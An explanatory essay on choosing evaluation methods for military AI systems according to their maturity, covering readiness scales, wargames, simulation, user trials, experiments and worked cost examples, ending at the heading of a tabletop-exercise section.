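# Matching Evaluation Methods to the Maturity of AI Systems: Wargames, Simulation, User Trials and Experiments

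## Stages of development and kinds of evaluation

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it does, how well it does it, and what happens when people rely on it. The methods available depend on the system's maturity, meaning how far it has come from an idea to a working product. While a system exists only on paper, people can discuss it, build a wargame around it or model it on a computer. Once a version works, evaluators can give it to its intended users and measure the results. Armed forces have published most of the guidance on these methods and supplied most of the vocabulary, but little of the reasoning is specific to war.

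Evaluation is hard to time because designers make their most consequential decisions early, when changes cost little but there is nothing yet to test. NASA's *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, part of the US space agency's guidance for engineers, includes a cost curve from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains American procurement staff. The curve shows a project spending about 15 percent of its life-cycle cost during design, while the design commits about 75 percent of it. NASA cautions that the numbers vary from project to project and claims only that the general shape holds, so they are best taken as an illustration.

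AI software is easier to alter than an airframe, but it still depends on some hardware decisions made early in development. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, makes this point about military aircraft. Developers have to retrain a deployed model on data from the field, so the aircraft needs sensors that record usable data and a way to send the data back. These requirements for the aircraft have to be written long before a pilot has a model to try.

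### Concept, prototype and fielded system

An AI tool that would mark vehicles in drone video for an intelligence analyst is a conceptual system as long as it exists only on paper, with nothing the analyst could operate. This is true even if its developers already have a detection model that scores well on stored images, because the model is only a component until somebody connects it to a video feed and gives the analyst a screen. A prototype is a working but unfinished version that people can operate under test. A fielded system is the finished product in ordinary use for real work.

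Engineers use a finer measure, the technology readiness level (TRL). According to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, a NASA researcher devised the first such scale in 1974 with seven levels, and formal definitions followed in 1989. The present scale has nine levels. It ranks a technology by the setting in which it has been shown to work, from paper studies through laboratory demonstrations to real missions. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes the levels separately for hardware and software. The middle column below condenses the software version, and the right-hand column matches it to the three stages.

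| TRL | What exists | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific knowledge of the basic properties of the software | Conceptual |
| 2 | A speculative application; basic principles in code, with experiments on synthetic data | Conceptual |
| 3 | Separate pieces with limited functions, enough to check critical predictions | Conceptual, with some parts built |
| 4 | Key components that work together | Conceptual, with most critical parts built |
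| 5 | End-to-end software connected to existing systems or simulations; first prototype implementations | Early prototype |
| 6 | A prototype that handles full-scale, realistic problems | Prototype |
| 7 | A prototype with all key functions, ready for demonstration and test on operational hardware | Prototype |
| 8 | The complete product, debugged and documented | Finished, not yet proven in service |
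| 9 | A product that has worked in its operational environment | Fielded |

The line between concept and prototype therefore falls at about TRL 5, though not sharply. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Levels in the DoD*, TRL 5 still means components joined together in a laboratory, and a representative prototype appears only at TRL 6. The wording for TRL 6 also varies. NASA's title for the level refers to an "operational" environment, but its hardware description, like GAO's and the Pentagon's, refers to a "relevant" one, which may be a good imitation of the real setting. A system described only as "TRL 6" may or may not have been used where it is supposed to work.

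GAO places the move from technology development to product development at a minimum of technology readiness level (TRL) 6, and preferably TRL 7. But Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A companion scale, the human readiness level, rates how ready a technology is for the people who operate and maintain it.

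### The methods, and the pairs that people confuse

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which analysts, a commander and perhaps a lawyer each say how they would respond to a scenario where the vehicle-marking tool is in service. Usually there is no opponent and nobody scores the outcome.

A wargame is a contest in which players make decisions, rules or umpires settle the results, and those results shape the players' next decisions. For example, one team might search with an imaginary AI tool while another hides its vehicles and an umpire decides what the tool finds. The line between wargames and tabletop exercises is not firm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats opposition as perhaps the key characteristic of a wargame, and distinguishes wargaming from discussion that only confirms what participants already think. NATO Allied Command Transformation's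 *NATO Wargaming Handbook* is more permissive, allowing scripted events or scarce resources to replace a live enemy and players to settle outcomes by agreement. For these looser formats, the useful question is whether the consequences of participants' choices affect their later decisions.

A simulation is a model of a system and its surroundings, run over time. For the drone tool, it might combine terrain, weather and an assumed error rate for the detector, and run the same search many times. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes live simulation (real people, real equipment), virtual simulation (real people, simulated equipment) and constructive simulation (simulated people, simulated equipment).

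Official definitions are partly to blame for the confusion between wargames and simulations. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, quotes an American joint definition of 2006 under which a wargame was "a simulation, by whatever means" of an operation between opposing forces. NATO had a similar one. The UK Ministry of Defence set NATO's wording aside because it leaves out the players' decisions, and adopted a definition in which those decisions affect events and events affect them in turn. Defence Stories' *Wargaming* (2023), from the Canadian defence department, has the same core and adds that no actual forces take part. (The British are looser on that point, and count the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars as live wargames.)

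On this view, a simulation can determine who won an engagement in a wargame without being the wargame itself. NATO Allied Command Transformation goes further and classes an event in which an automated system makes the decisions as simulation-assisted analysis rather than a wargame. People can take part in a simulation, as pilots do in a flight simulator, but in a wargame their decisions shape the story and are the main subject of study. Appleget's *An Introduction to Wargaming and Modeling and Simulation* matches wargames to questions about human decision-making and simulations to quantitative questions. The two methods also produce different evidence. Analysts can rerun a computer model and change one input at a time, whereas no two wargames come out alike because players choose differently even from the same starting position. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore warns that a wargame can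 establish that something is plausible, but not that it is probable.

In a user trial, intended users carry out realistic tasks with a prototype while evaluators observe and measure. In an experiment, evaluators vary one condition, hold the others as constant as they can, and compare the results. Suppose twenty analysts work with the vehicle-marking tool for a week and find 80 percent of the vehicles in the footage. Designers can learn a great deal from watching them, but evaluators can't tell from that figure whether the tool helped, since the analysts might have found 80 percent by eye. To measure the tool's effect, evaluators need the same analysts, or similar ones, to work through comparable footage without it.

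The National Academies committee expects users to judge any AI capability against how the system performed before the AI was added. A trial that includes this comparison is also an experiment. The military uses the word "experiment" more broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence describes defence experimentation as a series of linked events that combine different techniques, so an event with "experiment" in its title may contain no controlled comparison.

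Demonstrations are easy to mistake for trials. In a demonstration, the builders or sponsors run the system under conditions they have chosen, to show that it can do something at all. The National Academies committee describes a 2020 training flight on which an AI algorithm controlled the sensors and navigation systems of a U-2 spy plane, while a test pilot flew the plane and oversaw the algorithm without intervening. This single flight with a test pilot showed that the arrangement could work in the air, but not how ordinary crews would use such an algorithm over months.

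The committee also describes the AlphaDogfight contest, in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated one-on-one air combat. Because the pilot was the agent's opponent, the score doesn't measure how well the two would fight on the same side. NASA's titles for TRL 6 and TRL 7 both use the word "demonstration", and its descriptions of those levels don't require the intended users to operate the system.

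### Improving a system and accepting it

Evaluators can use most of these methods either to find faults that designers can still fix or to decide whether a system is good enough to buy or field. Textbooks call these formative and summative evaluation. In formative evaluation, developers can change the tool between sessions, and it does little harm that the results then come from slightly different versions. In summative evaluation, the evaluators need one fixed version and criteria set beforehand, and they should preferably have no stake in the result.

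GAO makes a similar distinction for readiness assessments. Developers and managers conduct "knowledge-building" self-assessments to guide their own work, and independent teams conduct formal ones at the points where an organisation commits large sums. The experts GAO consulted favoured frequent self-assessment, though some worried that the full formal procedure would take so much time that managers would skip it.

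Mixing the two purposes does damage because people who think they are being graded stop taking risks. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some wargame players refuse to make any decisions for fear of being judged for a wrong one. Developers showing an early prototype are presumably also tempted to steer visitors away from its weaknesses. The opposite mistake is to treat an early finding as a pass. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers wargames more valuable early in a programme of analysis than late, and generally unsuitable as its final event. It also says that a wargame is not a validation tool on its own.

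### The tool and its users

Many AI tools should be evaluated together with the people who use them, as a human-machine team performing a task. A detector that finds nine vehicles in ten can make a team worse if analysts who used to spot the tenth stop looking for it. The need to evaluate the whole team was the main conclusion of a January 2021 workshop on operational testing at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). ARLIS's resulting paper, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, sets out three questions: whether the tool is useful, in that it solves the right problem at the right time for the right people; whether it is usable; and whether operators use it appropriately, neither ignoring its output nor relying on it where they should not.

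These are the views of a workshop, unsupported by measurements, and they apply to some systems more than others. The National Academies committee classifies AI by how much users interact with it. An AI *element*, such as a ground-avoidance function inside an aircraft, leaves its user little to do but accept or reject the output, and engineers can test much of it in isolation. An *independent system*, such as a tool that recommends options through a fixed interface, needs testing as a whole, and the user's trust in it is one of the complications. In a *joint cognitive system*, human and machine pass tasks back and forth and neither could do the job alone, so a test without the human leaves out part of the system. The committee warns that users who can talk to a system in ordinary language may wrongly expect it to behave as a joint cognitive system.

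### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have traditionally divided the testing of new equipment in two. In the US Air Force, according to the National Academies committee, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and contract terms, and helps engineers with the design. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system under conditions as close as possible to combat. US law, which ARLIS quotes, likewise defines operational testing as a field test of suitability for "typical military users".

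For aircraft, developmental and operational testing do not overlap. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental phase. Once it passes operational testing, the service can field it. The service later declares "initial operating capability", the point at which an ordinary unit can use the system effectively.

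The sequence assumes that the system in service is the same one that passed its tests, which is often untrue of AI. The committee regards it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Developers then retrain it, and the retrained model is in effect a new test article (the specific item under evaluation), which testers need to check under both the old and new conditions. ARLIS notes that this also creates a contractual problem, because a contractor normally answers for a system's performance until delivery, but a system that keeps learning has no final delivery. Both groups therefore want testing to continue throughout a system's life.

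The committee concludes that processes with a clear line between the two phases fail when applied to AI. It supports this with briefings from Air Force test leaders and an argument about how AI development works, but gives no record of AI systems that passed both phases and then went wrong in service. The case is also weaker for a model whose developers freeze its learning before deployment, which ARLIS describes as the historical norm. The old sequence still makes sense for such a model until its surroundings drift from the test conditions. The committee did find, in 2023, that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The few examples it knew of, such as the image-analysis programme Project Maven, had joined larger systems after fielding, outside the usual acquisition route.

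## How the stage of a system limits the choice of method

Discussions, wargames and simulations are possible from the start. A wargame, for example, needs only players, rules and a description of the system. User trials and experiments have to wait for a working prototype, since a user trial needs something that users can operate. Between these stages, evaluators can run mock-up sessions, in which a person or a script stands in for the AI. After fielding, they can also watch the system in ordinary use.

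A system's stage rules out methods that need a more mature system, but not methods that could have been used earlier. Evaluators cannot run a user trial of an idea, but a navy can wargame a system that has been at sea for ten years, and may learn something new because its opponents have changed. Whether an available method is worth using depends on other factors.

### Who states the rule

The rule is a synthesis, though several groups come close to it. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) report on a panel at the Seoul summit on responsible military AI. They observe that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when changes are difficult. They want methods that work earlier and throughout a system's life, but don't say which method belongs to which stage. Boardman and McNeish, who both work at Dstl, the British defence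 ministry's research laboratory, write about keeping humans in control of military AI in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They say that methods suited to each phase of the lifecycle still need significant work.

The nearest published statement of this limit comes from another Dstl project, which built AI assistants for officers who plan military campaigns. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues chose evaluation methods "appropriate to the low maturity level" of their designs. With these methods, evaluators can talk users through a design brief, have people mimic the AI (a technique called Wizard of Oz), or let users work with functioning code. This list covers the early stages well but leaves out wargames and systems in service.

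The table below extends the same reasoning to five stages.

| Stage | Methods that become possible | Question they can answer | Question they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Tabletop exercise, wargame, simulation with assumed performance | What might users and opponents do if the system worked as described? | Can anyone build it, and how often would those things happen? |
| Working component | Tests on stored data, simulation with measured error rates | How accurate is the component on data like the test data? | What will users do with its output? |
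| Mock-up | Design walk-through, Wizard of Oz session | Do users understand the output, and does it suit their work? | Will real software produce such output, and how will users handle its mistakes? |
| Prototype | User trial, experiment | Do users do the task better with the system than without it? | How will ordinary units use it after months of habit? |
| Fielded system | Monitoring, incident reports, repeat trials | What happens in real work? | What would have happened without it, unless comparable units work without it? |

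The middle stages can come in either order, since a mock-up needs no AI. The idea stage can also involve more detail than its name suggests. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop wargame by changing its rules and engagement statistics. The vehicles existed only as rules and statistics, but this was enough to explore how they might perform in a company-sized battle.

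### One system through five stages

Suppose an army wants an AI tool that suggests routes for supply convoys, and so far the tool exists only as a two-page description. Evaluators run a wargame in which one team plans convoys using routes from an umpire, who follows the logic in the description, while an opposing team lays ambushes. By the fourth turn, the opposing players have noticed that the routes keep crossing the same bridge, and they wait there. The designers then require the tool to offer several good routes and vary which one it lists first. They still don't know whether a real enemy would notice the pattern so quickly, or whether anyone can build a tool that predicts journey times well enough to be useful.

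Developers then train a model on records of past journeys. Its typical error on records held back from training is 6 minutes on paved roads and 35 minutes on dirt tracks. Analysts simulate several thousand convoys with those errors and find that schedules break down mainly when a journey includes two or more tracks, so the developers collect more data on tracks. These tests don't show whether a transport officer would take the advice.

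For the mock-up, designers draw the screen and have an experienced planner in the next room choose the routes. Eight officers use it for an afternoon. Most ask why the tool did not choose the shortest road, so the designers add a line that gives the reason. The officers also say that they trust the tool, but this is weak evidence that they would trust the working model, because the planner does not make the model's mistakes.

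With a working prototype, the evaluators can run a proper comparison. Twenty-four officers plan similar journeys with and without the tool, half starting with it and half without. They finish a third sooner with it. But the evaluators have planted a few routes over a bridge that has since closed, and the officers accept most of them. In response, the designers show the age of the road data beside each route, and instructors add a lesson on checking it. The trial lasts only a week, which is too short for habits to settle.

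After the tool has been in service for four months, usage logs show that officers take the top route nine times out of ten and hardly look at the others. If the top route does not vary enough, opponents may be able to predict the convoys again. The evaluators return to the method they started with and run a new wargame, this time with the real tool, because it is an inexpensive way to find out.

### When the parts differ in maturity

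The convoy tool moves through the stages one at a time, but real systems are often at several stages at once. In January 2024 Turner and colleagues evaluated the Stakeholder Mapper, a planning aid that identified who had an interest in an event and what each party wanted. It was built on Falcon 40B, an existing large language model (a model that generates text). Developers had built a proof-of-concept agent around the model, using documents about the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. Another program, Tinman, was meant to pass requests between the planners and the agent, but it did not fully work yet, so members of the research team performed some of its functions.

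An assessor would call the language model alone mature but would probably put the whole arrangement no higher than TRL 4. This mixture of software and human work also determined what the evaluators could learn. They could see how planners reacted to real model output and to a real wait of 10 to 15 minutes, during which the planners returned to their own discussion. Because people picked the questions out of the planners' conversation, the evaluators could not learn whether software could pick the right ones.

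A second evaluation, in March 2024, revealed a fault that a mock-up might well have hidden. The agent was meant to propose "decisive conditions", the circumstances that would give a commander a marked advantage, mainly by analysing critical vulnerabilities. The team had too little data on those vulnerabilities, so the agent worked mostly from the campaign's intended end state. The planners thought some of its proposals were poor and spent extra time working out where they had come from. A person playing the agent would probably have filled the gap from general knowledge, and nobody would have noticed the missing data.

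Turner and colleagues' evidence is weak, as they expected. The only users were two former planners who belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. Their finding that planners and agents did better together than either would have done alone comes from watching those two people and talking to them afterwards. This is reasonable grounds for continuing to develop the system, but not for buying it.

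Uneven maturity is a further problem for agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software) and the deployed system (agents, operators and their organisation). Evidence about the model may not carry over to the other two. Each of an agent's outputs becomes its next input, so small errors can compound. If each step were 98 percent reliable, and errors were independent and uncorrected, a chain of 20 steps would succeed only about 67 percent of the time. Components that each produce valid outputs can also contradict one another when combined.

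Richard and colleagues conclude from a review of 240 documented testing practices that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave, though it may support narrower ones, for example about a bounded set of missions.

In practice, evaluators can rate each part of a system separately and ask which methods the least mature part rules out. An unfinished part need not delay testing, since a person can stand in for it, but evaluators can't then draw conclusions about that part.

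### Browne and Bailey's alternative to the TRL scale

Browne and Bailey object that a TRL 7 model can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They also argue that the TRL scale records whether engineers have integrated and demonstrated a technology, but does not explicitly account for data quality, how well users can understand the model, or whether they trust it too much or too little.

Browne and Bailey keep the idea of staged milestones but add five criteria:

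- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour stays within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement.
- **Justified confidence:** tests across varied and difficult conditions show that the system works within an acceptable risk.
- **Governance:** named people answer for the system, control its versions and monitor it after fielding.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions in which the system will work.
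- **Human readiness:** operators and commanders have the training and procedures to use the output, and know its limits.

A system must meet every criterion, so a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, a vision model trained mostly on daytime images would rate poorly on data readiness for night work, however impressive its demonstration, and its developers would know that they needed more images taken in poor light. However, Browne and Bailey allow that an urgent need may justify deploying a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided that leaders know about the shortfall and plan around it.

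The framework is more informative than a single number, but much of the difficulty remains. Browne and Bailey set no general pass marks. They concede that judging alignment is partly normative, that complete assurance is arguably impossible, and that governance can become box-ticking. They argue that the framework is feasible based on existing tools and practices, not on a programme that has used it.

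This criticism is stronger against some uses of the TRL scale than others. TRL 7 is weak evidence that an AI system is fit to field, but it still indicates that there is something users could try out, which is all the matching rule requires.

### Human readiness levels

The human readiness level (HRL) scale, set out in an American standard in 2021, also has nine levels. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) show how it might apply to a machine-learning model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs are most urgent. The table summarizes the standard and the human side of their example.

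| HRL | What the level requires | In the maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human behaviour and performance | Study the tasks and roles of engineers and managers |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines | Choose design guidelines, perhaps sketch an interface |
| 3 | Requirements to support human performance | Specify how results and alerts reach staff |
| 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of designs | Staff rank repairs in simulated scenarios with an early prototype |
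| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in realistic part-task simulations | Staff do this with a high-fidelity prototype and a validated model |
| 6 | Mature design, demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulation or real setting | Staff use the model inside the work-order system, for routine jobs and emergencies |
| 7 | Tests in the operational environment with representative users | Staff use the final integrated system in a live environment |
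| 8 | Tests and approval of the completed system in mission operations | Staff work through the full range of scenarios |
| 9 | Successful use, with systematic monitoring | Experts review performance, bias and data privacy periodically |

This is close to a published guide for matching methods to stages, but it offers little help at the lowest levels. Levels 1 to 3 call for research and requirements but include no method for exploring how an opponent or a headquarters might respond to the system. Browne and Bailey fill part of that gap by suggesting, as one milestone for human readiness, a tabletop exercise in which leaders work out how the AI would fit into their decisions.

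Yalim and Handley also propose changing the scale so that a system must pass both a technical and a social check at each level before moving on. At level 4, for example, developers must have trained the model to its performance target, and maintenance staff must have tried a prototype. This would prevent developers from perfecting a model before asking who will use it.

Browne and Bailey instead expect that human readiness may lag behind the other criteria, because operators need the real system, or a very good simulator, to train on. Much of this disagreement is over what "human readiness" means. The early human readiness levels require only that developers understand the users and their tasks, whereas Browne and Bailey are thinking mostly of trained operators. The proposal is harder to apply to a language model bought from outside, which arrives largely complete before anyone has studied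 the people who will use it, so the two checks cannot advance together. It is sensible to treat the technical side as unproven until the buyer has tested the model on the buyer's own task.

Yalim and Handley acknowledge other limits. Running both checks takes expertise in AI and human factors, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Many of the social criteria, such as "appropriate interpretability", lack standard measures. Generative models, whose output varies unpredictably, may require a fundamental rethink. They also say there is still no robust evidence that the framework reduces errors or saves money.

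### Decision, risk and cost

When several methods are possible, the choice should depend mainly on the decision at stake. Turner and colleagues began with 65 concepts and cut them to eight through discussion with Dstl and the defence ministry's futures staff. Discussion was reasonable there because a poor pick would have wasted only some research time. Accepting a system into service requires stronger evidence. Boardman and McNeish expect acceptance tests to include users working in a live or simulated environment for many of the requirements that would keep an AI system under human control.

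The decision may also be a choice between two models, where a method that looks adequate can mislead. Helmer and colleagues point out that a system with 95 percent AI reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90 percent, if users struggle to correct the first system's errors. They give no measurements, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose users catch and correct 10 percent of the first model's errors and 70 percent of the second's. The first team then gets 95.5 percent of cases right and the second 97 percent. Now suppose that users of the second model also overrule 2 percent of its correct answers. Their team drops to 95.2 percent, slightly below the first. Evaluators couldn't tell which team would do better from the models' scores alone, so they would have to test both models with users.

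Risk to participants can rule out a method that the system's stage allows. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the American think tank CNAS, summarises a white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to those of real use. If the system is a weapon or a self-driving vehicle, such conditions can endanger the participants and anyone nearby, so evaluators may have to use a simulator even when the prototype is ready for outdoor tests. The experts accept simulation if test plans state when evaluators will use it and how they will validate it. This condition is hard to meet when people are part of the system, because Helmer and colleagues hold that nobody can yet simulate human-machine teams in a validated way.

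The experts in the CNAS summary also want testers to choose methods based on how well they can understand the algorithm. Testers can read the rules of a simple route planner, but with a neural network they mostly have to sample its behaviour, which takes many more runs. Browne and Bailey would vary the effort by risk, giving a logistics tool a lighter assessment and an autonomous weapon the full one.

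Cost limits tests with people the most. Helmer and colleagues say that testing AI typically takes massive numbers of runs, while most systems will get tens of human participants at best. Suppose 20 users each work through 10 cases with a prototype that fails in one case out of 500. The trial has only about a 33 percent chance of revealing the failure. Automated tests can cover thousands of cases and locate the conditions in which the model fails. Evaluators can then test those conditions with the few users they have.

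### What an early game is worth

A small calculation can help a team that already plans a user trial decide whether to pay for a wargame first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that the convoy tool's design leads to predictable routes. If it does, players have a 40 percent chance of finding the fault in a wargame, and evaluators have an 80 percent chance of finding it in a later trial if it is still there. The fix costs 1 unit after the game, 5 after the trial and 10 after fielding, when somebody is bound to notice the fault.

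| Evaluation | Expected cost of the fix | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 10 = 3.00 | 0 |
| Game only | 0.3 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10) = 1.92 | 1.08 |
| Trial only | 0.3 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Game and trial | 0.3 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6) = 1.20 | 1.80 |

The 6 in the last row is the expected cost of fixing a fault that the players missed, which is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10. The trial alone saves 1.20 units, and the game and the trial together save 1.80, so the game is worth adding if it costs less than 0.60. That figure is the chance that the game reveals the fault multiplied by the saving from finding it early, or 0.3 × 0.4 × (6 − 1). If the team has already run the game, the trial saves a further 0.72 units instead of 1.20.

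The result depends heavily on how fast the cost of a fix rises. If the cost rose from 1 to 2 to 3 units, as it might for software that is easy to change, the game would add only about 0.14. If a fault in service cost 100 units because convoys were lost, the game would add 2.76.

The calculation also assumes that a fault is equally hard to find in the trial whether or not the players could have found it. If the players find only faults that the evaluators would have caught anyway, the game adds 0.48. If they are especially good at finding faults that the evaluators would miss, it adds as much as 0.78. Wargames have some advantage in finding such faults, since an opposing team can exploit a pattern that a trial without an opponent would never expose.

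False alarms reduce the value of a wargame. Players may become convinced of a fault that the design does not have, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame can show only that something is plausible. If this happened in 20 percent of games on a sound design, and each false alarm led to a needless fix costing 1 unit, the expected waste would be 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14, and the value of the game would fall to 0.46.

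A real team would have to guess most of these inputs, but it can also calculate how likely the players must be to find the fault for a game to be worth running. If a game costs 0.2 units and false alarms are rare, that chance must be above 13 percent.

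## Wargames and tabletop exercises for systems that do not yet exist

A wargame about an AI system that nobody has built uses rules in place of the system. They specify how often the imagined tool finds its target, how long it takes and what makes it fail, and the players plan around them. Like any wargame, it needs a clear question, suitable players and an umpire both sides trust, but much of the extra difficulty is in writing the rules.

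NATO Allied Command Transformation prefers to wargame early in a programme of analysis, but it requires the sponsor, the person or office that asks for the game, to bring a problem before the team designs anything. After the game, analysts should examine its insights by other means, such as simulations, experiments or further games. One of the handbook's sample problems is an organisation that doesn't understand how to use autonomous surveillance where satellite positioning and timing are unavailable. A game suits that problem because much of the answer depends on what people choose to do.

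### Question, scenario and players

Suppose an army is considering the vehicle-marking tool for drone video, which so far exists only on paper. It wants to know whether the tool's marks should go straight to the artillery, which is fast, or pass through an analyst first, which prevents some mistakes. The wargame's designers meet the sponsor and agree on an aim, objectives, a product and dates. NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests at most three or four objectives, with any others dropped or left for another game. The designers also need to know how the sponsor will use the results. If analysts plan to feed the players' decisions into a simulation, note-takers have to record them in far more detail than a summary would need.

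The scenario has to force the players to face the question. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for Dstl, describes games that explore a new concept, such as an autonomous land vehicle, at the smallest scale that will test it. For the marking tool, that might be one Blue brigade headquarters looking for one Red supply battalion in wooded farmland. The designers put farmers with tractors on the roads, because Blue could skip the analyst without penalty if nothing else resembled a truck.

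Three officers play the Blue headquarters, and a Red team that knows the opponent's methods hides the trucks. The facilitators tell each team its goals at the start. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants players who are qualified for their roles, and sees little evidence that uninformed players produce useful new insights. Nobody has experience using an unbuilt system, so Blue gets a one-page card describing the tool, and an engineer sits in the room to answer questions. If the card overstates what the tool can do, Blue's plans will rely too much on the tool. The designers play through the game before the event, partly to find rules that nobody can follow.

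### Turning a capability into a rule

According to its description, the tool will mark 90 percent of the vehicles visible in a frame of video. Blue should have a lower chance of finding a hidden Red unit in a turn that represents half an hour, because a drone first has to fly over the right part of the wood, and the trucks have to be visible between the trees. If the designers put those chances at 60 and 50 percent, Blue's chance of finding the unit in one turn is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. A roll of 5 or less on a twenty-sided die (25 percent) is close enough.

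The difference matters because the chance of detection accumulates over turns. If the trucks stay put for three turns and each turn is an independent chance, Blue finds them 61 percent of the time at 0.27 per turn and 99.9 percent of the time at 0.9. Under the careless rule, hiding barely helps Red. The game would then appear to show that the tool defeats concealment, although the designers had assumed this before play began.

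Other properties of the tool need their own rules, and each rule should leave somebody with a choice. All the numbers here are invented.

| On paper | In the game | The choice it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Marks 90 percent of visible vehicles | A drone over the unit's area finds it on a roll of 5 or less out of 20 | Blue: which woods to search |
| An analyst checks each mark | Blue gets the confirmed position one turn late | Blue: fire now, or wait and perhaps hit an empty wood |
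| Mistakes some tractors for trucks | For each group of tractors under a drone, the umpire secretly rolls a ten-sided die; on a 1, the tool marks them as military | Blue: whether one mark is enough to fire on |
| Loses its video link under jamming | Red may jam one area per turn, but Blue then learns roughly where the jammer is | Red: protect the trucks or the jammer |

Designers should write down where each number came from. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against borrowing combat tables from hobby wargames without checking their sources, and against using tables from industrial-age warfare for future digital battles. The US Naval War College holds forums where military and scientific experts agree on probabilities for common engagements, which adjudicators look up during play. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work in the college's wargaming department, describe this practice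 in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* and suggest that simulations run beforehand could supply ranges of outcomes for the tables.

For an unbuilt AI tool, many entries in such a table will be guesses, but a team can test whether a guess matters by running one session in which the drone finds trucks on a roll of 5 or less and another in which it finds them on 2 or less. If Blue stops waiting for the analyst in both, that behaviour probably doesn't depend on the designers' estimate of the detector's performance.

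Some capabilities are hard to express as a single die roll. Breaking Defense (2019) described a US Army game in which an overarching AI coordinated a platoon's drones and ground robots. The AI ran on several small servers carried by the robots, so losing one would not stop the others. A designer could represent this by letting robots act together as long as one server survives. Players could learn whether an enemy would target the servers, but not whether anyone can write the coordinating software, because under this rule the software already works.

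### Playing a turn

The US Army War College's War Room describes a course game that follows a typical sequence. Instructors issue an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters, and each team has an hour to submit a plan for finding the enemy. The digital map shows students only their own forces and the enemy forces they would realistically have identified. Turns can cover very different lengths of time. On the second day each turn covers a month, and on the third day two turns cover 72 hours of fighting.

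In the marking-tool game, Blue sends a drone over the northern wood. The umpire rolls a die behind a screen and reports that the tool has marked a group of vehicles. Blue's commander can fire now or wait a turn for the analyst. She fires, and doesn't learn until the discussion at the end of the day that she hit a line of tractors and that Red had been parking its trucks among them since the second turn.

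In that turn the rules settled the outcome. But suppose Red covers its trucks with tarpaulins to make them look like hay trailers, which no rule foresees. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes several ways to adjudicate. An expert can decide what the tool would make of the tarpaulins. The players can discuss it and agree on the likely result, perhaps with a dice roll weighted by their estimate, as they do in a *matrix game*. The umpires can consult a simulation or a table derived from data. Or they can stay within the fixed rules and treat the tarpaulins as having no effect. Fixed rules are consistent and quick but blind to new ideas, while an expert can handle anything and may be wrong about all of it. Most games mix the two. NATO Allied Command Transformation's test is whether the players and the eventual readers find the method credible. (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre has also begun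 to try AI in wargaming roles, as NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports.)

Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, insist that designers fix the rules in advance and that players know them. Otherwise, they argue, outcomes depend on chance or the umpire's whim, and players have no reason to think hard. Umpires may change a rule between turns if they tell the players before the next decision. This requirement is hard to apply to an unfamiliar AI system, since a real enemy would not know the tool's detection rate. A workable compromise is to tell Red what its own intelligence service might know, such as that the tool works badly under trees.

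### Discussion, record and analysis

Players' decisions are a poor guide to what they think of a tool. Two Blue commanders may both decline to fire on a mark, one because he distrusts the tool and the other because he is saving shells. Only the first commander's reason tells us anything about the design. Ellison and Shepherd point out more generally that players can reach identical decisions through quite different reasoning. A note-taker should therefore ask for reasons as soon as a team has decided, before the outcome influences the answer. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends that each team have at least one or two analysts, and that they record the umpires' reasoning as well as the results.

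After the game, the analysts sort their findings. Some point to a fault in the design, such as a screen that never showed Blue whether an analyst had checked a mark. Others raise questions that need a different method, such as how often the detector would mistake a tractor for a truck. Still others come from the game's own rules. For example, Red may have jammed the drones every turn because the scoring didn't penalize it for losing a jammer.

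### A tabletop exercise: UNIDIR's procurement scenario

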